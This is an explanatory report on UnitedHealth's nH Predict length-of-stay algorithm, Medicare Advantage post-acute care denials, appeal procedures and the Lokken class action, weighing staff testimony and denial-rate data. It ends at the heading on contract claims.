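# UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm and the Medicare Advantage care-denial lawsuit

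## How a coverage decision is made and where nH Predict enters it

nH Predict is a software tool that estimates how long an older patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages nursing and rehabilitation care on behalf of health insurers and that UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought in 2020. In a series of articles for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported that naviHealth was cutting off payment for patients' care in step with the tool's estimates. That November the families of two patients who had died brought a class action in federal court in Minnesota, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the tool take the place of physicians in deciding when to stop paying. UnitedHealth answers that only physicians deny coverage,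 and that they do so without relying on the tool.

Neither side disputes that naviHealth runs nH Predict on UnitedHealth's members. They disagree about what happens between the algorithm's estimate and the notice that ends payment. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed that February, gives the company's account at length. The brief argues the company's case against handing over documents, and its concessions are the most useful part.

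### Who pays for an extra day

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and nursing facilities directly. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits instead, under contract with the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. More than 31 million people had a Medicare Advantage plan in early 2023. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, insured 29 percent of Medicare Advantage members in 2024, according to *AI-Generated Denials*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*.

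CMS pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member that varies with the member's expected health costs but not with the care the member later receives. An extra day in a nursing facility therefore costs the insurer money without adding revenue. Traditional Medicare creates the opposite incentive, to provide more care. Ross and Herman write that for decades nursing homes made large margins by keeping patients as long as they could, and sometimes billed for care that was unnecessary or never delivered. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress wanted private plans to hold such costs down. CMS accepts that insurers will review care to do so.

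Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, reported in a 2022 paper that naviHealth saved more than 20 percent per episode of post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation that follows a hospital stay. Ross and Herman calculated from this that UnitedHealth saves several hundred million dollars a year. The government caps the profit an insurer may keep from Medicare Advantage. But the market analyst Spencer Perlman told Ross and Herman that the cap does not apply to companies that provide care, and that an insurer that owns such companies can pay itself.

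Most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is also lower, so a shorter stay is not in itself a wrong to the patient. A legal test unrelated to cost determines whether an insurer has ended payment too early.

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation every day, and if that care "as a practical matter can only be provided in a skilled nursing facility". A patient who needs a therapist twice a week does not qualify, and neither does one who needs daily therapy but can get it just as well at home. CMS counts intravenous treatment as a skilled service. According to a naviHealth training document that Ross and Herman obtained, a feeding tube counts only if it supplies 26 percent of the patient's daily calories. The patient does not have to be improving, since skilled care may be necessary just to keep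 a condition from getting worse.

The 100 days of Medicare coverage that families often hear about is the maximum in traditional Medicare after a three-day hospital stay, and a patient receives all of it only by meeting the coverage test throughout. The test is based on that patient's needs on the day of the decision, not on how long other patients stayed.

### naviHealth and its owners

naviHealth grew out of SeniorMetrix, a small analytics firm with an algorithm for post-acute care. Tom Scully, who had run CMS under President George W. Bush and had become a partner at the private equity firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe, came across it as the Affordable Care Act of 2010 was taking effect. He bought it for $6 million, renamed it and raised another $50 million. The offer to insurers was that naviHealth would manage members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital and that both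 would share any savings.

Scully sold naviHealth to the conglomerate Cardinal Health in 2015 for $410 million. The private equity firm Clayton, Dubilier & Rice paid $1.3 billion to take it over in 2018, and Optum bought it in May 2020 for $2.5 billion, according to Ross and Herman, who report all three prices. naviHealth was already working for UnitedHealthcare when Optum bought it. UnitedHealth Group says that work began around July 1, 2019, and that nobody used nH Predict for its Medicare Advantage plans before that date.

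naviHealth has always had clients besides UnitedHealthcare. It has managed care for Humana, several Blue Cross Blue Shield plans and many regional insurers. Together with UnitedHealth's, these insurers' plans covered more than 15 million people in late 2023, about half of all Medicare Advantage members. A naviHealth denial may therefore be on behalf of an insurer other than UnitedHealth.

The naviHealth name is mostly no longer used. STAT's *UnitedHealth discontinues a controversial brand amid scrutiny of algorithmic care denials* reported the decision to drop it in October 2023. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* dates the change to 2024 and gives the new name as Home & Community Care, while BenefitsPRO (2025) calls it Optum Home & Community. The defendant in the lawsuit is still named naviHealth, Inc.

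### What goes into the tool and what comes out

A naviHealth employee enters the patient's main diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation, then works through a series of menus. Ross and Herman watched an employee do this for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The employee had to answer how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. The software searches for similar cases in a database of about six million past patients. It produced an estimate of 17 days for this man within minutes.

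The length of stay is one item in a report of about six pages. According to UnitedHealth Group, the report also covers the functional gains to expect during the stay, the caregiver support the patient will need afterwards, the risk of a return to hospital, the intensity of therapy, and where similar patients went after discharge. The underlying data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities. For that reason, the company says, naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which offer more intensive treatment, so a refusal to pay for care in one of those would not involve nH Predict.

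A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the database covers other Medicare Advantage members and includes details of their location and "social vulnerability", but declined to give more detail. How the software decides that two patients are similar is not public, and a magistrate judge refused in March 2026 to order the release of the source code. Optum told Becker's that the tool is not generative AI, which fits the description of it as a search for matching past cases. The most serious gap in the public record is the lack of any published study of the tool's accuracy. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether an estimate of 17 days is reliable to within a day or to within two weeks.

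Even an accurate forecast would not settle whether a patient still needs care. Suppose five patients similar to a new one stayed 10, 12, 14, 20 and 27 days. Their average stay, 16.6 days, is an exact forecast for the group, but two of the five were still in the facility on day 17, one with ten days to go. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told Ross and Herman that if the projection is an average, ending coverage at that point cuts off the patients who are sicker than average. She added that conditions change during a stay, often suddenly, and that a forecast from the first days cannot account for an infection in the second week.

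The lengths of past stays also reflect more than medical need. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," said Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms. One patient may go home on day 10 because her daughter can take her in, another because he cannot afford to stay, and a third because the insurer has stopped paying. The database records all three as ten-day stays. If it includes many stays that insurers cut short, the forecasts will be too short as well, and the next early cut-off will look normal. The forecasts could also be too long where nursing homes kept people longer than they needed. Nobody can say which effect is larger without access to the data.

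The forecast can still help with planning. A family that expects a discharge in about two weeks can order a ramp or arrange home care. Several former naviHealth employees told STAT that the tool had helped them understand patients' likely needs, and that they objected to how managers applied it.

### From admission to the decision

According to UnitedHealth Group, about 2,300 clinicians work for naviHealth. About 2,000 are care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve coverage but not deny it. About 122 are medical directors, the physicians who decide any case that may end in a denial.

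The first decision is prior authorization, the insurer's review before care begins. It takes place while the patient is still in hospital, and about 460 coordinators work on it. UnitedHealth says that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny care at this stage. It also says that coordinators have not used it for any part of these reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then. A current and a former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had screened requests for skilled nursing care with the algorithm until the summer of 2023.

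Once the patient is in the facility, naviHealth runs the tool to produce the report. The company told STAT that its policy is to wait until the facility's own staff have evaluated the patient. But Gloria Bent, whose husband had a UnitedHealthcare plan, said naviHealth phoned her in 2022 with a discharge date before anyone at the facility had examined him. According to a training document, coordinators were to raise the tentative date with the patient and the facility on the first visit, and to speak to them again one or two days before a denial. naviHealth says it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, but Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, said she often saw the report itself only after filing a legal complaint.

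Next the coordinator sets a date for the continued stay review, in which the insurer decides whether to keep paying. About 1,500 coordinators do this work. By UnitedHealth Group's own account, the nH Predict forecast has a role in the coverage process at this step. The company says coordinators use nH Predict "to assist in setting dates for medical necessity review", but that each coordinator remains responsible for the schedule and sets it by clinical judgment.

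The date of a review determines when a patient is at risk of losing coverage, though not the review's outcome. If coordinators follow the forecasts, a patient with a forecast of 12 days comes up for a possible denial nearly two weeks before a patient in the same condition with a forecast of 25. UnitedHealth compares these reviews to the periodic assessments that federal law already requires, but the comparison is loose. The regulation the company cites requires the facility, not the insurer, to assess the patient by the eighth day and again when the patient's needs change, regardless of any forecast. Ross and Herman describe a closer link between forecasts and reviews than the company admits. They report that naviHealth told coordinators to time reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date, and set them targets for keeping stays close to the forecast.

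On the review date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorizes more days or, if unable to establish that the stay is medically necessary, refers the case to a medical director. Medical directors, who have had eight to twelve weeks of training in Medicare's criteria, review each patient's clinical information individually and approve or deny coverage. UnitedHealth says they apply those criteria "without relying on nH Predict", which does not rule out that they see its forecast.

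### Notice and appeal

After a denial, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which states the date payment will end. The patient should receive it at least two days before that date, according to a handout from the Idaho Department of Insurance (2024). If the notice is late or invalid, the insurer must keep paying until two days after the patient receives a valid one, under the regulation in FindLaw's *Notifying enrollees of termination of provider services*.

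The notice gives little information about who made the decision or why. The standard form, CMS's *Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage*, attributes it to "your provider and/or health plan". The specific reasons are in a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, which only patients who appeal receive, according to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*. A patient who accepts the date and goes home may never learn the reasons.

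The first appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent reviewer under contract with CMS. CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review* says that a timely appeal over the end of a stay bypasses the insurer's own review, although STAT's first article said the insurer hears the first appeal. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, the insurer must prove that ending coverage is correct. It must also send the patient a detailed explanation, including the facts of the case and any internal policy or rationale behind the decision, by close of business on the day it learns of the appeal. The patient can ask for a copy of whatever the insurer sent to the reviewer, which is one way an nH Predict report might be disclosed. Patients who miss the deadline or leave before the end date keep a right to this fast appeal under a change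 that CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances* announced in November 2024.

The later levels are slower. The time limits below are those in Medicare Interactive's *MA Ending Care Appeals Packet*.

| Level | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast appeal | Quality Improvement Organization | By noon on the day before care ends | By the day care is due to end |
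| Second review | The same organization | 60 days | 14 days |
| Hearing | Administrative law judge, Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals | 60 days | No limit |
| Council review | Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No limit |
| Court | Federal district court | 60 days | No limit |

A patient who loses the fast appeal has to pay for the rest of the stay or leave the facility. Patients who stay and win a later appeal get their money back, but until then they need enough money to pay, or a facility willing to wait for it.

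A patient who wins an appeal may not keep coverage for long either. The insurer can review the case again and issue a new notice, and coverage can end two days later. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes an 80-year-old UnitedHealthcare member who filed more than ten appeals during one stay after a hip operation. It also reports figures from Acentra Health, the Quality Improvement Organization for 29 states. Between May 2024 and April 2025, 27 percent of the Medicare Advantage notices Acentra reviewed were repeats within the same stay, and its reviewers disagreed with the insurer in 77 percent of appeals against repeat notices. These figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers in those states, not just UnitedHealth, and include only cases that patients contested. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that repeat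 notices are sometimes issued because an obstacle to going home, such as the lack of a ramp, has been removed, and sometimes because the company disagrees with the reviewer.

Acentra Health's *Webinar Questions and Answers* advises insurers to base decisions to end coverage on "clinical status, not timelines".

### The case of Frances Walter

Frances Walter was 85, lived alone in an apartment in Wisconsin, and was allergic to pain medicine. She entered a nursing home in 2019 after shattering her left shoulder. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, but it had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care. nH Predict estimated her stay at 16.6 days.

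Ross and Herman obtained records in which naviHealth repeatedly cited the forecast when assessing whether she met the coverage requirements. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days again and asserted that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Security Health Plan stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that June record that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

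The procedure formally matched UnitedHealth's description, since a physician made the decision and cited a Medicare criterion. But the physician also had the forecast and included it in the reasoning, and payment stopped the day after the forecast period ended. This is hard to reconcile with a tool used only for planning. It is weaker evidence about UnitedHealth, which did not own naviHealth until the following year. That June, naviHealth had not yet begun managing UnitedHealth's plans, and the company's statement that medical directors do not rely on nH Predict concerns its own members.

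Walter appealed, and more than a year passed before a judge ruled. STAT describes a federal judge, most likely an administrative law judge, who is the first judge an appeal reaches. The judge found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and held that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to continue her recovery.

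## How to judge whether the tool drove denials

Frances Walter's records link one denial to one forecast. The much broader claim against UnitedHealth is that, across thousands of stays, payment for patients' care ended earlier or more often than it would have if naviHealth had not used nH Predict. Nobody outside the company has the data to make that comparison directly. Outsiders have staff testimony, some internal documents, and several sets of denial rates, but most of the rates are for a different decision from the one in the lawsuit.

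### Targets, complaints and discipline

STAT's investigation began with a tip from an employee at a small nursing home, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. Ross and Herman interviewed five former naviHealth employees for their July 2023 article and three for the November one, most of them anonymously. Former employees who talk to reporters are not a random sample of a company's staff, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the internal documents.

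One of these documents set out a care coordinator's performance goals for 2023, which included keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict had forecast. The target for 2022 had been 3 percent. naviHealth pooled the days across patients, so if the forecasts for ten patients added up to 100 days, their stays could total no more than 101 days. If one patient stayed nine days longer than forecast, the other nine would have to stay a combined eight days less than forecast.

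The tightening may be smaller than it looks, because the 2023 document counted short stays, in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. These stays lower the total and make a target easier to meet. The 2022 document did not mention them.

A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1 percent figure came from company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. She said supervisors did not apply it to individual patients or judge an employee on it alone. Over hundreds of thousands of stays, the average would fall within 1 percent of a well-calibrated forecast without pressure on anyone, but chance has a larger effect on a single coordinator's average. If a coordinator handles 300 patients a year with an average forecast of 17 days, and actual stays typically differ from their forecasts by eight days in either direction, chance alone would move the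 coordinator's average by about half a day, or nearly 3 percent. Even with unbiased forecasts and sound decisions, the coordinator would overshoot a 1 percent target in roughly one year out of three.

The target applied to individual employees. Besides the one coordinator's goals, Ross and Herman obtained a presentation that tracked coordinators against the target each month. The coordinators met it early in 2023 but were above it by the summer. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her that spring for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal doesn't show how much the target alone mattered. UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to do so.

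The evidence above concerns coordinators, who cannot deny coverage. The evidence about physicians is thinner. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained in internal messages that physicians were cutting off patients whom coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two of those patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics on the algorithm's predicted discharge date. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". These messages are better evidence than later recollections because the employees wrote them two years before the lawsuit and not at a reporter's request. But a physician who skimmed files and denied most of them would provoke the same complaints even without a forecast. A senior naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaints and trains its physicians to read every document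 in a case.

The patients' stories give mixed evidence on how closely payment followed the forecast. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member in Wisconsin, broke her leg in 2020, after UnitedHealth had bought naviHealth. Her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict forecast a stay of 15 days, and the notice ending payment came a couple of days after those 15 days, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. A judge later ruled that her treatment, billed at almost $40,000, should be paid for in full. In Gary Bent's case, naviHealth first told his wife to prepare for July 4, 2022, then dropped that date and issued its first denial on July 23. She never learned how the company had arrived at July 4, but if it was the forecast, payment continued for 19 days past it.

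Former employees who objected to how managers applied the tool said its forecast was a guide before Optum bought the company and a deadline afterwards. If they are right, a simple table of average stays by diagnosis, enforced with the same targets, might have done similar harm.

### Denial rates in the Senate report

The most detailed figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Senator Richard Blumenthal. The staff collected more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together insured nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. They also asked each insurer how many prior authorization requests it had received and denied for each type of facility, data that CMS did not require insurers to report. The rates below come from the insurers' own numbers.

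| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
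| Humana, long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for the three settings combined rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

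The figures in the table cover only refusals to admit patients, whereas the lawsuit concerns patients whom UnitedHealthcare admitted and then stopped paying for. The Subcommittee staff obtained one nH Predict forecast for a patient in a nursing facility, but it appears to be Walter's. The report cites STAT for the claim that managers pressed staff to follow the algorithm. The two investigations are therefore barely independent sources on stays cut short.

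Patients across all Medicare Advantage plans filed about 96,000 fast appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage in 2020 and more than 227,000 in 2022, according to data Ross and Herman took from Medicare's contractors. Enrollment grew by only half between 2019 and 2024, so it cannot explain the whole rise. But the count covers every insurer, and it could have risen because more patients learned to appeal.

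Pandemic suspensions of prior authorization may have distorted the middle years of the Senate figures, but they do not explain the overall rise in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing. Insurers could suspend prior authorization during the public health emergency, and Humana did so for skilled nursing facilities in parts of the country in 2020, 2021 and early 2022. Denial rates should fall during suspensions and recover afterward, which is roughly Humana's pattern. UnitedHealthcare's rate instead rose every year and ended at nine times its 2019 level, on 27 percent more requests. The Senate staff also found no sign that members' need for such care had fallen. However, the ninefold increase partly reflects a very low starting rate. At 12.6 percent, UnitedHealthcare still denied skilled nursing less often than CVS.

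Whether nH Predict explains the rise in denials depends partly on when UnitedHealthcare started using it. A federal magistrate judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) that the company's post-acute denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company also dates first use to July 2019. But the Senate staff found a March 2021 agenda with plans for "moving" Medicare Advantage members' post-acute care to naviHealth, and they treat 2022 as the first full year. If the later date is right, the denial rate for skilled nursing had already tripled before the move. Both dates could be correct if naviHealth took over in stages.

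Two comparisons suggest that the tool was not the main cause of the denials. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, through a contract that covered the same software under an earlier name, but its denial rate for skilled nursing was lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose steeply in inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care, where the company says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. Multiplying UnitedHealthcare's denial rates by its number of requests gives about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, about 40 percent of them in those two settings.

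That second comparison relies on the company's description of where it uses the tool. Notes to a January 2022 presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital "to determine optimal" placement. If the tool helped choose between a nursing facility and a rehabilitation hospital, it could have contributed to denials of both types of care. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made admission decisions.

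The Subcommittee staff found automation other than nH Predict at UnitedHealthcare in the same period. One model approved some requests automatically and left the rest for human reviewers. In April 2021 a company committee heard that testing had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the increase was due to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. It also approved a program that pointed reviewers to relevant evidence and saved six to ten minutes per request. All three insurers maintained that automation could only approve requests and that people made every final denial. The staff did not claim to have disproved this, and called the data troubling whether technology or human discretion was responsible.

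Denials can rise without an algorithm. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of those hospitals, and the staff found no document linking the increase to predictive technology. Ross and Herman report that until November 2023, naviHealth also had written rules requiring its frontline reviewers to send a physician most requests from permanent nursing home residents and many from people with dementia or wounds. A current and a former employee said the physicians usually refused these requests. naviHealth disputed that and said such cases were complex enough to need a physician. Nobody has reported when the rules began, so their share of the increase is unknown.

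### The "90% error rate"

The best-known number in the case is from the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), in which the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew its model had a 90 percent error rate. *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage* explains that they infer the tool's inaccuracy from how often denials are reversed, through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. The 90 percent is thus the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and it doesn't measure how well the tool forecast the length of care patients turned out to need.

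The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Together, the two figures give very little information about denials in general. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all of those were correct, to 99.98 percent, if all were wrong.

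The 0.2 percent figure matches the appeal rate that KFF, a health policy research organization, calculated for 2021 for plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act, so it probably does not describe Medicare Advantage. Medicare Advantage members or their providers appealed 11.5 percent of denied prior authorization requests in 2024, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

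Federal inspectors have since published figures for skilled nursing admissions alone. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of them. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. Scaled to 10,000 denials, the three sets of figures look like this:

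| Source and decision | Appealed | Reversed | Upheld | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Class Action Complaint*, UnitedHealth denials | 20 | 18 | 2 | 9,980 |
| KFF, all prior authorization, 2024 | 1,150 | 928 | 222 | 8,850 |
| HHS OIG, skilled nursing admission, June 2024 | 1,800 | 1,710 | 90 | 8,200 |

So insurers themselves reversed at least 17 percent of skilled nursing denials. That figure is much more reliable than the 90 percent one, though it still concerns admissions. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document that the hospital supplied later. AHIP, the insurers' association, made this point about the inspectors' findings, Healthcare Dive reported.

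Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate probably exaggerates the share of all denials that were wrong. Sampling denials whether or not anyone appealed avoids this problem. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used such a sample. Of the sampled prior authorization denials from 2019, 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules, which would amount to about 85,000 wrongful refusals that year. Post-acute care was among the areas where the inspectors found such refusals most often. The audit covered many services and insurers, so 13 percent is not nH Predict's error rate either, but it shows how much lower the error rate among all denials can be than the reversal rate among the few that patients appeal.

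In the 2026 figures, naviHealth processed half of all the skilled nursing requests and denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the skilled nursing denials that its members appealed, according to Healthcare Dive. A company that reverses almost every appealed denial is either receiving much better paperwork on appeal or denying many requests it should have approved. The inspectors said they could not tell from their data whether the denials were inappropriate, and the comparison does not adjust for how sick each contractor's patients were.

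These numbers support the complaint that naviHealth refuses too much care, but nH Predict may not be the cause. UnitedHealth said in a 2026 court brief that coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization since May 2023, and a current employee told Ross and Herman that the practice stopped that summer. If either account is right, something other than the forecast was producing the refusals in June 2024. One possible cause is how reviewers treat people who already live in nursing homes. Across the 19 insurers, reviewers denied 40 percent of these people's requests, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. naviHealth also had higher denial rates than other contractors for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where it says it does not use the tool.

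### How a forecast could cause denials it never issues

The tool could raise denials during a stay even if every physician ignored its forecast, because a short forecast that brings the first review forward also adds reviews. Suppose a physician who never sees the forecast wrongly ends payment in one out of ten reviews of patients who still need care. A patient who has one review before recovering has a 10 percent risk of losing payment too soon. With four reviews, the risk is 34 percent if the mistakes are independent.

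Targets would affect denials through the coordinator's choice between approving more days and referring the case to a physician. If physicians deny 60 of every 100 cases they receive, a coordinator who refers 200 cases instead of 100 produces 120 denials instead of 60. The physicians' denial rate stays the same, and each can truthfully say that the forecast played no part in the decision.

The forecast could also discourage a nursing home from arguing for a longer stay. In a training document, naviHealth told coordinators how to respond if a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to say that the projection came from similar patients nationwide and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth told STAT that the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. If the nursing home gave up at this point, the physician would have less evidence on file to support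 one.

naviHealth's case records could settle most of this. For each stay, an investigator would need the forecast, the date of every review, the coordinator's recommendation, the physician's decision and the date of any notice of non-coverage. Notices that cluster just after the forecast date would suggest that the tool mattered, although scheduling reviews for that date would produce a cluster too. A better test would compare patients in the same condition on the same day of their stay who had different forecasts. If those with short forecasts lost payment more often, the forecast made a difference. To separate the physicians' part from the coordinators', the same comparison could be run only on cases that reached a physician. UnitedHealth's account predicts no gap there.

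If coordinators responded to the target, stays should have moved closer to the forecasts when the target fell from 3 to 1 percent. If naviHealth took over UnitedHealthcare's plans in stages, the plans that moved later could serve as a comparison group for those that moved first. Independent physicians could also estimate the error rate, which the 90 percent figure does not measure, by reviewing a random sample of notices without seeing the forecasts.

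Some of these records may emerge in the lawsuit, where the magistrate judge has ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it evaluated and paid coordinators. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, requested others in 2026 letters to UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The published letter, to Humana, asks for yearly counts since 2023 of notices of non-coverage, the average stay before a notice, and how many patients received another notice after winning an appeal (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*). These figures would finally cover stays cut short rather than admissions refused. Without each patient's forecast, they could show that stays were getting shorter but not whether nH Predict was the reason.

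## How the denials are being challenged in court

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He went from the hospital to a nursing home and was well enough to begin physical therapy in early July. His estate alleges that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 19 days of therapy because it considered him safe to go home, though his therapists' notes still described his muscles as "paralyzed and weak". His appeals failed. The family says it paid about $150,000 to keep him in the facility for another year, until he died in July 2023.

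UnitedHealth Group disputes little of this outline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It admits the hospital stay, the fractures in his records, the therapy in early July, and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It pleads that it lacks knowledge of much of his medical history and the family's costs, a response that counts as a denial in federal court. It denies outright that nH Predict replaced physicians.

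### The plaintiffs

The estates of Lokken and another patient, Dale Tetzloff, filed the complaint on November 14, 2023. An amended complaint, filed in April 2024, covers eight patients from five states. Tetzloff's estate is no longer among the plaintiffs. Of the eight patients, only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner are still suing in their own names, and estates or a family trust represent the others. The plaintiffs want to represent UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members nationwide, with subclasses that include members who lost benefits. They seek damages and an order to stop the practice.

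Some of the eight cases test the claim against nH Predict better than others. William Hull went into hospital after a cardiac arrest in June 2023. On July 24 UnitedHealthcare refused to authorize his admission to a skilled nursing facility, and four days later he was back in hospital. Buckner's first denial, in November 2023, was also a refusal of admission, and she won her appeal within three days. If coordinators stopped using the tool for admission decisions in May 2023, as UnitedHealth says, its forecast played no part in either refusal. Lokken, Kell and Carol Clemens lost coverage during a stay, when coordinators do use the tool to schedule reviews, according to the company.

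The plaintiffs' lawyers named their sources in written answers from September 2025. They later attached those answers to a brief, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues' *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). They cite STAT's reporting, the Senate investigation, conversations with more than 150 people who believe naviHealth and the tool denied their claims, and information from three former naviHealth employees. One of the three was a medical director, and her account could matter more than the others because public evidence about physicians is limited.

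### Suing before the appeals are finished

Patients cannot normally take a Medicare dispute straight to court. Under the exhaustion requirement, they must first claim the benefit and then pursue administrative appeals until the Medicare Appeals Council issues a final decision. None of the plaintiffs had received that decision, and UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the whole case.

The plaintiffs argued that they were challenging how UnitedHealth makes decisions, not any one decision about benefits. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in his February 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. He wrote that the plaintiffs ultimately objected to the loss of coverage, so the requirement applied to them, but he excused them from meeting it.

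A court deciding whether to waive the exhaustion requirement considers whether the claim is separate from the claim for benefits, whether delay would cause irreparable harm, and whether further appeals would be futile. Tunheim found that the plaintiffs failed the first condition but met the other two. The harm is irreparable because repayment years later cannot undo an injury that got worse while a patient went without care. He based his futility finding on allegations that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins and pays the few claims that get close to a final decision, so that no patient ever gets the final decision needed to go to court.

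UnitedHealth's own dates for one plaintiff, Frank Perry, fit the first allegation. He received a notice of non-coverage on May 10, 2023, won his appeal on May 13, and received another notice on May 15. But he lost both appeals against the second notice, so the reviewer evidently accepted that coverage could end by then. The second allegation is harder to check. Dolores Millam, the UnitedHealthcare member with a broken leg, got her care paid for only after she won before a judge, so the company does not always pay before a hearing.

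The waiver of the exhaustion requirement may not last. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Tunheim's, has not settled whether plaintiffs must meet all three conditions. If they must, the case would fail because Tunheim found that they did not meet the first. He also had to assume that the allegations were true, because UnitedHealth had challenged only the complaint as written. UnitedHealth has kept exhaustion among its defenses, and if it challenges the facts, he can weigh the evidence on futility.

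### Why the contract claims survived

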